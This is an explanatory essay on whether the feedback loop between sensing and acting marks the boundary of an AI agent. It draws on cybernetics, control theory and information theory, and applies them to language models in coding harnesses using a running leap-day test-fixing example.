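# The feedback loop between sensing and acting as the boundary of an AI agent

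## Feedback loops and the question of where an agent ends

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A robot's boundary is fairly easy to identify because its cameras, motors and computer share one body. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no body and produce only text. But a program can respond to that text by overwriting a file or sending a payment, and a person can do what it recommends. The agent in these cases could be the model alone, the model together with the software that carried out its text, or a larger system that includes the person.

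Under one proposal, the loop criterion, an agent includes everything needed to close the feedback loop between sensing and acting. To apply it, one traces an action to its effects, the effects to whatever senses them, and what is sensed to the next action. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines, animals and societies that took shape in the 1940s, and from control theory, the branch of engineering used to design systems such as thermostats and autopilots.

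### Open and closed loops

In a closed loop, a system's outputs change something it later senses, and what it senses changes its later outputs. A household thermostat is the usual example, and *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the first chapter of an engineering textbook, describes each part of the loop. A sensor measures the room's temperature. The controller, in the same box on the wall, compares the measurement with the reference value, the temperature someone has set. If the room is too cold, the controller signals the actuator, the device that can change the temperature, in this case a gas furnace. Room temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity the loop holds near its target. Heat leaks out through the walls and roof, faster in a wind or when somebody opens a door. Engineers call such an outside influence a disturbance.

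In the textbook's example, it is 50°F outdoors, and at 6 a.m. the thermostat setting goes up from 55°F to 65°F. The furnace lights and the room warms until it is slightly above 65. The controller shuts the furnace off, the house cools to slightly below 65, and the furnace comes on again. The controller needs no information about the insulation or the weather. In a draughty house, the furnace runs for more of the day, provided it can produce more heat than the house loses.

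A boiler on a timer heats the same house in an open loop, which means that the effects of its earlier outputs don't influence its later ones. It burns for its set two hours whether the rooms are cold or hot.

The textbook puts numbers on the difference with a simplified model of cruise control in a car. On a level road each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill slope takes off 5 mph. With *u* for the throttle angle, *w* for the slope in per cent and *y* for the speed, this gives

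*y* = 10*u* − 5*w*.

An open-loop controller with a target speed *r* sets *u* = *r*/10 and leaves it there, so that *y* = *r* − 5*w*. At a target of 65 mph, a 1% hill slows the car to 60. A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall, *u* = 10(*r* − *y*). Substituting this into the first equation gives

*y* = (100*r* − 5*w*)/101.

The same hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph instead of 5. But even on a level road, the car settles at about 64.4 mph, slightly below the reference value. This controller opens the throttle only when there is a shortfall, so some shortfall has to remain. Engineers commonly compensate by setting the reference value a little high. The open-loop controller is exactly right on a level road if its designer knew the engine exactly. If the engine is 10% weaker than the designer assumed, the car goes 10% too slowly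 and nothing corrects it.

A feedback loop keeps steady only what its sensor measures. One of the textbook's authors put new ovens against the wall behind his thermostat. Their heat now makes the thermostat shut off the heating, so his study goes cold whenever dinner is baking on a winter day.

Control engineers divide the thermostat's loop into the controller and the plant, which is the part of the world the controller acts on. They count the furnace as part of the plant, along with the house, because their design problem is to find the right signal to send to the furnace. Someone explaining what keeps the house warm would more likely group the furnace with the thermostat, although the diagram of the loop is the same in both cases.

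### What a language model computes, and what surrounds it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, from the tokens before it. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes how it generates text: the model computes a probability for each possible next token, a program draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the input, and the computation runs again. Because the draw is random, the same input can lead to different outputs. The input at each step, called the context, contains the user's instructions, the text generated so far, and anything else added to it. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, don't change during use, so information from one conversation reaches the next only if it is added to the context as text.

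*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats the model as a function that takes one sequence of tokens, up to a hard length limit, and returns another. Information about the effects of its output can reach the model only through its context.

The harness is the program that builds the model's context and executes its tool calls, which are requests for actions. It first adds a description of each available tool to the context, including its name, its parameters and what it does. To call a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments instead of ordinary prose. The harness executes the request, for instance by running a command on a computer, and includes the result in the next context.

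*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates the cycle with Ark, a research prototype of a coding agent, which is a system that reads, writes and runs software. On each turn, the program assembles a context from its standing instructions, the task description and a memory of earlier results. It queries the model for the next tool to run, runs that tool on the local machine and records the output in memory. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that a provider typically hosts the model in a data centre and the harness reaches it over the internet, so a loop that edits a file on a laptop may pass through a data centre in another country on every turn.

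Researchers use the word "agent" for different things. In *Context Compaction Theory*, the agent is the program that sends text to the model, receives tool calls from it and executes them, and the model is something the agent consults. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), treats the agent as a combination of a model, a harness and a "scaffold", its term for additional software that supplies tools or memory. Gunsilius and colleagues want to rerun a coding agent many times on altered data to find out how its choice of analysis depends on the results. The agent they rerun therefore includes the model, the harness, the tools and the settings, but not the data or the human researcher. Each usage suits its purpose, but they cannot all be right about what acted.

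The choice of boundary matters when something goes wrong. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update to the harness can fundamentally change how a coding agent behaves even though the model stays the same. The update may change which tools are available, what the harness keeps in the context, or when the cycle stops. If a coding agent starts repeating the same steps the day after such an update, someone who takes the model to be the whole agent will look for the fault in the model instead of the harness.

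### One failing test, three arrangements

Suppose a company's software has a function that counts the days between two dates, and it gives the wrong answer when the dates fall on either side of 29 February. A test, a short program that runs the function and compares its answer with the correct one, fails. Someone asks a language model to make the test pass. This can happen in at least three ways.

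- **Arrangement A.** The model writes a fix, and there the exchange ends. Perhaps somebody uses the fix and perhaps nobody does. No result ever enters the model's context.
- **Arrangement B.** A harness applies the fix to the file, runs the test and returns the output to the model. If the test still fails, the model's next output can be a different fix.
- **Arrangement C.** A person copies the fix into the file, runs the test and pastes the output back into the conversation. The person is a human relay, someone who carries text out into the world and results back while adding little judgement of their own.

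The thermostat terms apply fairly well here. The controlled variable is the test result, and the reference value is a pass. Running the test serves as the sensor, and editing the file serves as the actuator. A disturbance might be a colleague who changes a related file during the job, or a software library on the company's machine that differs from the version the fix depends on. As with the thermostat near the ovens, the loop controls the sensor's reading, so a function can pass this test and still miscount in some other year.

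Arrangement A is an open loop with respect to the test, so an incorrect fix stays incorrect, though a correct one works, just as the fixed throttle works on a flat road. Arrangements B and C both close the loop. If the person in C pastes exactly what the harness in B would have returned, the two contexts can match character for character, and the model then computes the same probabilities for its next token. Any difference between a model in a harness and a model with a human relay must therefore lie outside the model.

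### The argument for the loop criterion

The case for the criterion fits into four steps.

1. An agent adjusts what it does to the effects of what it did.
2. That requires a closed loop.
3. Whatever is needed to close the loop is part of the agent.
4. So the agent ends where those parts end.

The second step adds little to the first, because a system that adjusts to the effects of its own actions is by definition in a closed loop.

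The AI alignment researcher Alex Flint gives a modern statement of both steps in the post *Feedback is central to agency*. Flint suggests that an agent seems to be a device that "creates a feedback loop between the world and itself", so that its behaviour depends on the consequences of its earlier behaviour. His reason is that an agent must cope with many different environments. If a driverless car only has to travel one precisely known route on an empty road, its builders can program every turn in advance. Once there are other vehicles in unknown positions, the list of turns is useless, and the car has to adjust to what its sensors pick up. Flint identifies an agent by its ability to move the whole system around it, here the car and the road together, towards a target in a wide variety of environments.

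A device in a feedback loop can be very simple. A thermostat's rule is feed-forward, meaning it turns a reading into a command and nothing inside it feeds back. The loop exists only because the furnace warms the room and the room warms the sensor. This matters for language models because a part that only turns inputs into outputs can work in a closed loop or an open one, depending on what surrounds it.

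Flint contrasts the thermostat with cars that plan. Such a car simulates many possible manoeuvres and searches for one that works. This search is a feedback loop inside the larger loop in which the car moves and other drivers respond. Adaptive behaviour does not require planning, however. A tree runs no internal search that anyone knows of, yet it regrows a lost limb and shifts its roots when its water source moves.

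*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) supports the first step in a more demanding form. Chai and Railton hold that adjustment to "feedback from doing" is inherent in agency, and by feedback they mean a discrepancy between what the system expected and what happened. A simple thermostat registers a gap between a reading and a setting, but it has no expectation to compare with the result. They also treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including goals, planning and learning from feedback. A motion-sensitive light switch, which has only a fixed response to a stimulus, ranks near the bottom, without "much by way of agency". Their account therefore makes feedback central to any developed agent, which is somewhat weaker than the strict requirement in step 1. Reid and colleagues are stricter than Chai and Railton, and don't call a system an AI agent unless it has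 a cycle of planning, acting and observing the outcome.

This does not yet establish where the agent ends. Flint's post takes the device and the world as given and draws no boundary between them, which is harmless when the device is a car. His longer essay, *The ground of optimization*, instead treats the optimiser and what it optimises as one physical system. Flint calls the degree to which an observer can separate the two "duality". A robot moving a vase has high duality, but he argues that it makes no sense to ask which part of a tree does the optimising. If that is right, a system may plainly have feedback without having a clear boundary between agent and world.

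Only the third step introduces the boundary, and it is the disputed step. The conclusion follows only if the step means that the agent consists of what the loop needs and nothing else. Otherwise the agent might extend beyond the loop. The word "needed" is also broad. The cyberneticists Ross Ashby and Gregory Bateson were willing to treat organism and environment as one system, but anyone who wants a narrower agent has to explain why the room is not part of the thermostat, even though the loop needs a room to heat. In arrangement B, "needed" might cover only the model and the harness if read strictly, but read loosely it also covers the test, the computer that runs it and the file with the bug.

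## The whole circuit as the unit in cybernetics

The idea that an animal forms a circuit with the things it acts on is older than cybernetics. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934), in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, called this circuit a function-circle. Half of it runs from an object to the animal's sense organs, and the other half runs from the body parts the animal acts with back to the object. What the animal perceives is its perception world, what it produces is its effect world, and the two form "one closed unit", the animal's environment. This environment contains far less than the physical surroundings. A tick waiting on a branch picks out butyric acid and ignores nearly everything else, and its whole environment consists of three things it can sense and three things it can do.

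The circle closes because acting changes what the animal senses. In a commentary on these ideas, Shores (2017) gives the example of a cow and a flower. The taste of the stem leads the cow to eat the flower. Eating it removes the taste, and once the cow is full, it stops looking for anything that tastes that way. This fits the definition of a closed loop, although it has no equivalent of a thermostat's setting. Uexküll called the animal's world a closed unit, with the animal as the subject at its centre, so the loop does not make the flower part of the cow.

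### Purpose as negative feedback

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a 1943 paper by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, used the same kind of circuit to explain purpose and became one of the founding texts of cybernetics. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to a wartime project in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the behaviour of a system that keeps reducing the gap between the current state of affairs and a goal.

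In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock's designer has a purpose, but its hands do not move towards a final condition. A gun works equally well when fired at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is different because signals from the target correct its course. This is negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the system does next.

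"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives the example of lifting a glass of water to drink. A person doing this chooses the goal and does not command particular muscles to contract in a particular order. In patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, the hand can swing more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, spilling the water. A machine whose corrections overshoot behaves in much the same way, and the paper suggests that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback.

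The paper describes negative feedback as a requirement of all purposeful behaviour, but then allows for purposeful behaviour without it. Its example is a snake that strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after the start can alter the strike. The snake had to see the frog beforehand, so there was a signal from the goal at some point. Whether the snake is in a closed loop seems to depend on how long one watches it. A single strike is an open loop, but a snake that misses, looks again and strikes again is correcting itself.

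The paper offers almost no help in drawing boundaries. Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with an object already "relatively abstracted from its surroundings" and then examine its inputs and outputs, so the boundary is set before anyone looks for feedback. The torpedo's loop runs through the target ship, yet they call the torpedo purposeful, not the torpedo and the ship together. Their argument ties purpose to feedback, which helps with the first two steps of the case for the loop criterion but doesn't support the third, that everything the loop needs belongs to the agent.

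### A dividing line that can move

The psychiatrist Ross Ashby (1952) arrived at the question of the boundary in *Design for a Brain* while trying to explain how a mechanical nervous system can learn behaviour that suits its surroundings. He described both the organism and its surroundings as lists of variables that an experimenter could in principle read off dials. He defined an organism's environment as the variables that affect the organism and the variables that its behaviour changes. This definition is functional, so it does not depend on what anything is made of or where the skin is.

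Ashby uses the example of a person riding a bicycle. If the rider pulls the right hand back, the front wheel turns and the points where the tyres touch the road begin moving right. The rider's weight is now to the left of those points, so the rider starts to fall left. Organs of balance in the ear register the fall, and a trained nervous system responds by pushing the right hand forward. Predicting what happens next requires variables from all around this circuit, including the angle of the handlebars, the sideways movement of the tyres, the state of the muscles and the rider's tilt from the vertical. Ashby says that the tilt can be assigned to either the rider or the environment, and the prediction is the same in both cases.

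Some circuits are easy to miss. Walking on a smooth pavement depends on sensory signals from the legs, although it looks like a series of commands from the brain that would run just as well without them. In tabes dorsalis, a disease that stops incoming sensory signals from reaching the brain but leaves outgoing signals intact, people have severe trouble walking. Ashby had a procedure for finding out which variables act on which others, but even a complete map of a circuit doesn't mark a boundary within it.

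From this he concludes that if organism and environment are treated as one system, the line between them becomes "partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary". For example, when a mechanic with an artificial arm is trying to repair an engine, the arm can count as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. A sculptor's chisel can likewise count as part of the mechanism that shapes the marble or as part of the material that the sculptor's nervous system is trying to control.

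The boundary can also move inwards. The bones of the sculptor's arm can count as environment if the question is about the nervous system. A child learning to eat has to chew bread without biting its tongue, and for the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, both the bread and the tongue are parts of the environment to be managed. Ashby's argument supports a smaller agent as much as a bigger one, although people tend to use the loop criterion as a reason for making the agent bigger.

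The word "partly" in his conclusion matters because he grants that, anatomically, the distinction between organism and environment is unique and obvious. The line becomes vague only if one sets anatomy aside, and some people, such as surgeons, have good reasons not to. One practical reason he did so was that, later in the book, he wanted to treat one group of neurons as the environment of another. He defended such divisions as a verbal convenience, harmless as long as one keeps the whole system in view.

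He also warns that a property of the whole system is not necessarily a property of the nervous system, and that finding out what each part contributed may take detailed work. The same holds for arrangement B, the model working through a harness. The whole circuit produces a successful repair, so the repair alone doesn't establish how much of the success is due to the model.

### Following the pathways

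In *Form, Substance, and Difference*, a lecture given in New York in January 1970, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1970) asked what he meant by "my" mind. By then, cyberneticists had long since decided that what mattered in the circuit was the information going round it, not the energy, according to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*. Bateson described information as a difference that makes a difference to something further along. A map of a landscape, for example, records differences in height or vegetation. Even an absence can be a difference, since a letter that nobody wrote has no energy but can still bring an angry reply.

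Bateson then considers a man felling a tree with an axe. Each stroke depends on the cut left by earlier strokes. To explain how the cut develops, one has to trace differences around a circuit, from the face of the tree to the man's retina, through his nervous system and muscles to the flight of the axe, and back to the tree. An explanation that left out the tree could not account for where the next stroke lands. Bateson takes the simplest circuit of this sort to be the simplest unit of mind, and he is willing to call any unit that works by trial and error a mental system.

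Bateson's other example is a blind man who finds his way along a street with a stick. Bateson thought it was nonsense to ask whether the man's mental system ends at the handle of the stick, at his skin, or halfway down the stick, because the stick is a pathway along which differences travel. His rule is to draw the system's boundary so that it does not cut a pathway in a way that leaves the behaviour unexplained. If the behaviour is the man's walking, the boundary has to include the street, the stick and the man.

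When the man sits down to lunch, and the question is how he eats, the stick's messages no longer matter and it drops out of the system, even if he is still holding it. The boundary has moved because the thing to be explained has changed, and Bateson says outright that the limits of an individual mind must always depend on what we want to explain. He allows for different boundaries in other kinds of inquiry. The skin is a good boundary for an animal's energy budget, which sets food against heat and work, but not for tracing information.

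The rule implies less about agents than it may seem to. It places the street inside the unit, but few people would call the street part of the blind man. One can agree that an explanation must follow the whole circuit and still deny that everything in the explanation is part of the thing being explained. An explanation of how a fire spread has to mention the wind, which is not part of the fire. Bateson could answer that by "mind" he means the whole information-processing unit, so there is no further fact about what belongs to it. That answer is consistent, but it makes the claim a definition, which someone asking about agents need not adopt.

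In the same lecture he also placed a larger Mind in the ecosystem as a whole, compared it to what some people call God, and thought it dangerous to separate the mind inside the body from the mind outside it. He still described a hierarchy of smaller systems within the larger one, any of which we can call an individual mind, so his claim need not mean that there is one correct boundary very far out. He admitted that he did not know how to think in this new way. When he was cutting down a tree, he still thought that "Gregory Bateson" was cutting down the tree.

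### Finding what a system controls

The examples of the axe and the stick don't include a method for checking whether a supposed circuit controls anything. William T. Powers, a control engineer, supplied one as part of perceptual control theory, which applies feedback control to the behaviour of living things. Its central claim is that organisms vary what they do in order to control what they sense. As Powers (1989) writes in *Living Control Systems*, "To behave is to control perception." On this view, a disturbance is something the system works against, rather than a stimulus that produces a response. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example of a sugary meal, which disturbs the glucose level that the body keeps steady.

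The test for a controlled variable has four steps. The investigator first guesses which quantity the system is controlling, then works out how far a certain disturbance would move that quantity if nothing resisted. The third step is to apply the disturbance and compare the actual movement with the prediction. If the quantity moves much less than predicted, something is probably holding it in place. Finally, the investigator stops the system from sensing the quantity, since a system can control only what it senses.

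In his simplest illustration, a soldier stands at attention with one arm straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram should raise a limp arm about 30 degrees, but this arm moves only one degree, so the soldier is evidently holding it there. An officer then orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. The arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it drifts upwards and sideways, so the soldier must be controlling something else as well. When the investigator has the pilot fly about, the soldier's finger stays on the helicopter. The direction of pointing is a second controlled variable, and the soldier keeps it steady by changing the reference value for the arm's position.

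Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, tried the method on people at a computer screen. Four short bars (cursors) moved up and down side by side, each subject to its own random disturbance. One handle also moved all four, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Each person picked a cursor and held it as still as possible. Powers then compared how much each cursor varied with how much the handle and the disturbances should have made it vary. On his scale, zero meant no control and a negative score meant a cursor was steadier than predicted. Chosen cursors typically scored between −4 and −9, while the other three stayed between −1 and +1 on short runs. Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard ended the control, but covering any of the others made no difference.

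A version with one cursor gives the best argument for studying the circuit as a whole. The position of the cursor *c* was the sum of the handle position *h* and a random disturbance *d* that the person could not see:

*c* = *h* + *d*.

Somebody who holds the cursor at a chosen position *c*\* must therefore be moving the handle so that

*h* = *c*\* − *d*.

The handle's movements become a mirror image of the disturbance, which the person holding the handle cannot see. In these experiments, the correlation between handle and disturbance was normally above 0.99 in magnitude, while that between handle and controlled cursor was normally below 0.1. An investigator who looked only for strong correlations would dismiss the cursor as irrelevant, although the disturbance could affect the person only through the cursor.

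Powers then changed the computer program so that the handle had up to three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as at the centre. Most people noticed nothing and performed as well as before. But the curve relating their handle movements to the disturbance changed to match the inverse of the function he had programmed. Someone who had studied only the person's responses might have taken that curve for a law of human behaviour, though it was a property of the equipment. Powers estimated that people in these tasks cancelled about 97% of a disturbance, compared with about 99% for the closed-loop cruise control described earlier.

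Powers divides the circuit at the sensors and effectors. He argues that an organism controls its environment, and not the reverse, because the organism responds strongly to small changes in what it senses, while its surroundings usually weaken the effects that pass through them. This argument works less well for machines, since the large amplification in a heating system happens in the furnace, which engineers treat as part of the plant rather than the controller.

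He also held that an organism's reference values arise inside it, whereas a thermostat's come from whoever sets the dial. An experimenter can ask someone to keep the cursor level with a mark, but the person can choose to hold it an inch higher. Still, the disturbance test identifies the controlled variable, not where the controller ends. Covering the cursor stops the control, as would unplugging the handle or switching off the computer. The control depends on all three, and the test gives no reason to assign one to the person and another to the world.

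### Two questions about one repair

These writers make a strong case for the circuit as the unit of explanation, but where they draw its boundary depends on the question being asked. Ashby calls the line between organism and environment partly arbitrary. Bateson includes a blind man's stick in the system when explaining how the man walks, but not when explaining how he eats his lunch.

Applying Bateson's rule to arrangement B gives the same result. Suppose the test checks the number of days from 28 February to 1 March 2024. The correct answer is 2, but the faulty function returns 1 because it ignores the leap day. The model's first fix counts the leap day twice. The harness applies it, runs the test and returns a message that the function gave 3 instead of 2. The model's second fix removes the duplicate, and the test passes.

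The unit that explains why the test now passes has to include the model, the harness, the file, the test and the computer that runs them. A line around the model alone cuts the pathway by which its text changes the file. A line that leaves out the test cuts the message about the 3, and then only luck could explain why the second fix removed exactly the day that the first had added. The original request also belongs in the unit, but the person who typed it can stay outside, since the words in the context are enough. If the first fix had been correct, a smaller unit would do, because the explanation would run in one direction, from the model through the harness to the file and the test, and would not involve the returning message.

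The second question is why the model chose this fix, when replacing the whole function with a ready-made date routine would also have passed the test. The choice depended on the context at that step, the model's parameters and the random draw that picked each token. Bateson's unit includes any relevant stored data, so it includes the parameters. Once the context is given, the line can cut the pathway from the test without making the choice harder to explain, so the harness, the test and the file fall outside. They come back in if somebody asks why the message contained a 3. The model's training, which ended before this loop began, explains why the parameters favour small repairs over large ones.

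A defender of the loop criterion might reply that the first question is the one that matters, because agency is about effects in the world. That may be right, but this reason for choosing the question has to come from outside the loop. The choice would also include more in the agent than the defender probably wants, since the unit that explains the passing test includes the test and the file with the bug. Excluding them requires a further rule for dividing the circuit, and later writers have tried to supply such rules.

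## What it takes to close a loop

Ashby described how to test by experiment whether a particular machine works in a closed loop, without knowing what is inside it.

### Drawing the arrows

His example is Watt's governor, the device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of weights, which swing further apart as it speeds up. The distance between them sets the throttle, which controls the flow of steam to the engine. An experimenter who knows none of this first holds the flow of steam constant and tries various engine speeds. The distance between the weights changes each time, so the experimenter draws an arrow from speed to distance. With the steam still constant, the experimenter then varies the distance between the weights. The speed stays the same, so no arrow runs the other way. The same procedure gives arrows from distance to steam and from steam to speed,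 and the three arrows form a circle.

The general rule is to hold every other variable constant, start one variable at two different values, and compare how a second variable behaves. If the second variable's behaviour regularly depends on the first, there is an arrow from the first to the second.

The governor can't regulate anything during these trials, because holding the steam constant breaks the feedback loop. Ashby remarks that most physiological experiments also break a loop. In a study of spinal reflexes, for example, a stimulus produces a movement, but the experimenter doesn't let the movement alter the stimulus. Ashby thinks this is useful, even essential, for analysing a mechanism, as long as nobody forgets that an animal's movements can alter the stimulus outside the laboratory.

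A circle of causal arrows is good evidence of a loop, but not proof. Suppose a furnace keeps a room between 60°F and 70°F, and the room's one thermometer registers changes only below 50°F. An experimenter who tried a wide enough range of values would find an effect at every link, but in ordinary use no change would travel all the way around the circle. A safer test is to change one of the system's outputs and check whether a later output changes as a result.

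A closed loop also doesn't necessarily control anything. If someone fits one part of a thermostat backwards, a warm room gets more heat and the temperature keeps rising, even though each part of the loop still affects the next. Powers's disturbance test is a way to detect a quantity that the loop holds steady, so it would detect nothing in this room, while Ashby's procedure would still detect the loop.

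### Replacing the test's message

In arrangement B, a harness applies the model's fix and returns the test's output as a message. One arrow, from the fix to the message, is easy to establish, because the date function returned 1 in the unrepaired file and 3 after the model's first fix.

To find out whether the message affects the next fix, an experimenter can replace it with a fixed text, such as "The test has run," and keep the rest of the context the same. Two runs can differ even when the contexts match, so the experimenter has to run each version many times or compare the model's probabilities directly. Suppose the model removes the duplicated leap day in 80 runs out of 100 after the real message and in 20 out of 100 after the fixed text. The message then has a considerable effect on the fix. If the figures are about the same, the message has little or no effect, and the loop is open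 even though the harness keeps running the test.

*RLEF* (2024), a paper on training coding models on the results of running their code, includes an experiment of this kind. For each problem, the experimenters took an incorrect solution to a different problem, ran it against that problem's tests, and gave the model the resulting errors as if they were about the model's own code. These messages look like real feedback, so the comparison is fairer than one with an empty message.

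However, the exchange still ended as soon as the model's code passed the real public tests, so a request for another attempt correctly indicated that the last one had failed. The model could use that signal even if every word of the error message was irrelevant, for example by trying a completely different method. To remove this signal as well, an experimenter would have to ask for the same number of attempts whether or not one passed.

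### Effects that come back through the world

To close a loop, a system must respond to the effects of its own actions. Mutual influence between the system and the world is not enough. A street lamp with a light sensor comes on at dusk, so the world influences the lamp, and the lamp influences the world by lighting the street. If a hood keeps the lamp's light off the sensor, there is no loop, because the lamp would switch on and off at the same times even if its bulb were dead. Without the hood, the sensor registers the lamp's light as daylight and switches the lamp off, then switches it on again in the dark, over and over. This lamp closes the loop, although the hooded one is much better at lighting a street.

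*The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2015) formalizes Uexküll's function-circle as a diagram with four variables at each moment: the world, the sensors, the agent's internal state and its actuators. The state of the world determines the sensor reading, possibly with some noise. The reading and the agent's previous state determine its new state, which determines the action. The action and the current state of the world determine the next state of the world. Spread out over time, the circle becomes a chain that always runs forwards, and a closed loop is a path from one action, through the world and the sensors, to a later action.

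The diagram also contains a shorter path, directly from the agent's state at one moment to its state at the next. A boiler timer that counts off two hours uses only this path. Its later behaviour follows from its earlier behaviour, without any feedback from the house.

A language model in a harness has both kinds of path, since its context contains its own earlier text and the test's message. To separate them, an experimenter could have the harness leave the file unchanged after the model writes its first fix, without telling the model. The model's text would stay in the context, but the test would return 1 instead of 3. If the next fix differed from the one that usually follows a 3, the difference could only have come through the file and the test.

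In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) separated the two paths by changing the message instead. For each test case, Gumaan chose a tool call or a piece of code that would fail and calculated the probability that a model would write exactly that, using six small language models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan then repeated the calculation with the failed attempt in the context, followed by an error message, a report of success, or a neutral acknowledgement.

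All six models became more likely to write a failed action again after seeing its error message, although one would expect the message to make a repeat less likely. When Gumaan compared four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the attempt and its error message. About 83% of the overall effect also appeared with the neutral acknowledgement, so that share came from the presence of the model's own text and had little to do with the outcome. The error message itself had a small effect, making the models slightly less likely to repeat failing code in program repair but slightly more likely to repeat a failed call in simulated tool calls.

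The loop through the outside world was therefore closed, but its effect was weak compared with that of the model's own words. Someone who saw only that the model's behaviour changed after a failure would have attributed nearly all of the change to the feedback. These models are tiny compared with those in commercial coding agents, and Gumaan accepts that capable models generally benefit from error messages.

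Gumaan also tried a harness that deleted both the failed attempt and the error before asking the model again. Exact repeats became 2.6 times as common. The deletion opened the loop by removing every trace of the failure from the context. This returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake, and a model that always picks its most probable token will produce the same mistake again from the same context.

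*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a placebo-controlled study of small coding models, also supports the distinction. It attributes the benefit of repair feedback to the facts revealed by running the code, rather than to showing the model its failing code again.

A harness can also return text that the environment did not produce. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a model writes a program and then predicts its output for each public test. The model's next context contains the expected and predicted outputs, which it uses to decide whether to submit or change the program. A transcript could look just like one from arrangement B. But if the model predicts that its date function returns 2 when it really returns 3, nothing in the context can reveal the mistake. The model may well improve its code this way, as people do when they reread their own work, but the loop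 is open with respect to the test.

### Measuring influence in bits

An arrow shows that there is some influence but not how much. Information theory measures the amount in bits. The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about its value, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. The mutual information between two variables is the average amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other. It is the same in both directions, so it can't show which variable influences the other.

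Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, takes account of order. For two sequences *X* and *Y* of length *n*, it is

*I*(*X* → *Y*) = Σ *I*(*X*₁…*X*ᵢ ; *Yᵢ* | *Y*₁…*Y*ᵢ₋₁),

with the sum running over the steps *i* from 1 to *n*. Each term is the amount that the *X*s so far reveal about the present *Y*, beyond what the earlier *Y*s already revealed. Suppose a program acts just before each of ten fair coin tosses, and each action after the first copies the previous toss. Nine bits go from the tosses to the program's actions, and none go from the actions to the tosses. For any two sequences that take turns like this, the directed information one way and the directed information the other way add up to the mutual information between them.

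*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) generalises directed information so that the measurement can start and stop at any step. It defines an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions, and its empowerment as the directed information from its actions to its observations. Empowerment comes from earlier work by Klyubin and colleagues, who measured how much an open-loop sequence of actions could influence what an agent observes at the end. Capdepuy later extended it to agents that respond to observations along the way. Open-loop agents have no plasticity, and neither do agents whose actions depend only on their own past actions.

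Each side's actions are the other side's observations, so the agent's plasticity always equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment always equals the environment's plasticity. Abel and colleagues use the example of two poker players, Alice and Bob. Bob's influence over Alice's play is, by definition, Alice's plasticity.

They also prove that the two quantities can't both be at their maximum over a given stretch of time. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse has much to observe but no control over the light. At the other end, the lever completely determines the light, so the mouse has full control but nothing to learn. The rooms in between give the mouse some control and something to learn.

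Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. A system can meet this condition without a closed loop. Suppose the street lamp with the hood also has a camera pointed at the road, that the camera isn't connected to the switch, and that the switch occasionally misfires at random. The daylight readings affect the lamp's switching, which gives it some plasticity, and the switching affects the camera's pictures, which gives it some empowerment. Yet nothing the lamp does to the street affects when it switches. To rule out this case, the definition would have to require that the observations a system changes also affect its later actions.

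Hidden common causes are a more practical problem. Suppose a colleague updates a software library, which changes the test's message, and also adds a line about the update to the model's instructions. The new instruction changes the model's next fix. Someone who recorded only messages and fixes would find that the message predicts the fix, even if the model would have written the same fix with the message blanked out. Directed information accounts for causes that appear in the recorded past of the two sequences, but it can't account for an unrecorded instruction.

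The measure can also miss real influence. In arrangement B, the same file always gives the same test result, so an observer who knows the original file and every fix so far could work out the message without looking at it. The message then adds no information, and the measured plasticity is zero however well the model uses it. Abel and colleagues prove that measured plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment. They explain that an agent has nothing to react to if its environment could not have turned out differently. To give "could have turned out differently" a definite meaning, they suggest interventions, in which an experimenter deliberately changes the environment.

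Substituting the message is an intervention of that kind, and it deals with both problems. If a coin toss decides whether the model receives "returned 3 instead of 2" or "returned 1 instead of 2", no colleague's update can influence the choice, and the message is no longer predictable. The model receives one bit from the message if it always writes one fix after the first version and a different fix after the second, and zero bits if it ignores the message.

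### How much sensing can add

These measures give the strength of an influence but not what it is worth to a controller. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found a limit on its worth. They treat control as a reduction in entropy. The system starts in one of several possible states, and the controller tries to make its final state more predictable. If *X* is the starting state and *C* is the state of the controller after it has taken its reading, then

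Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*).

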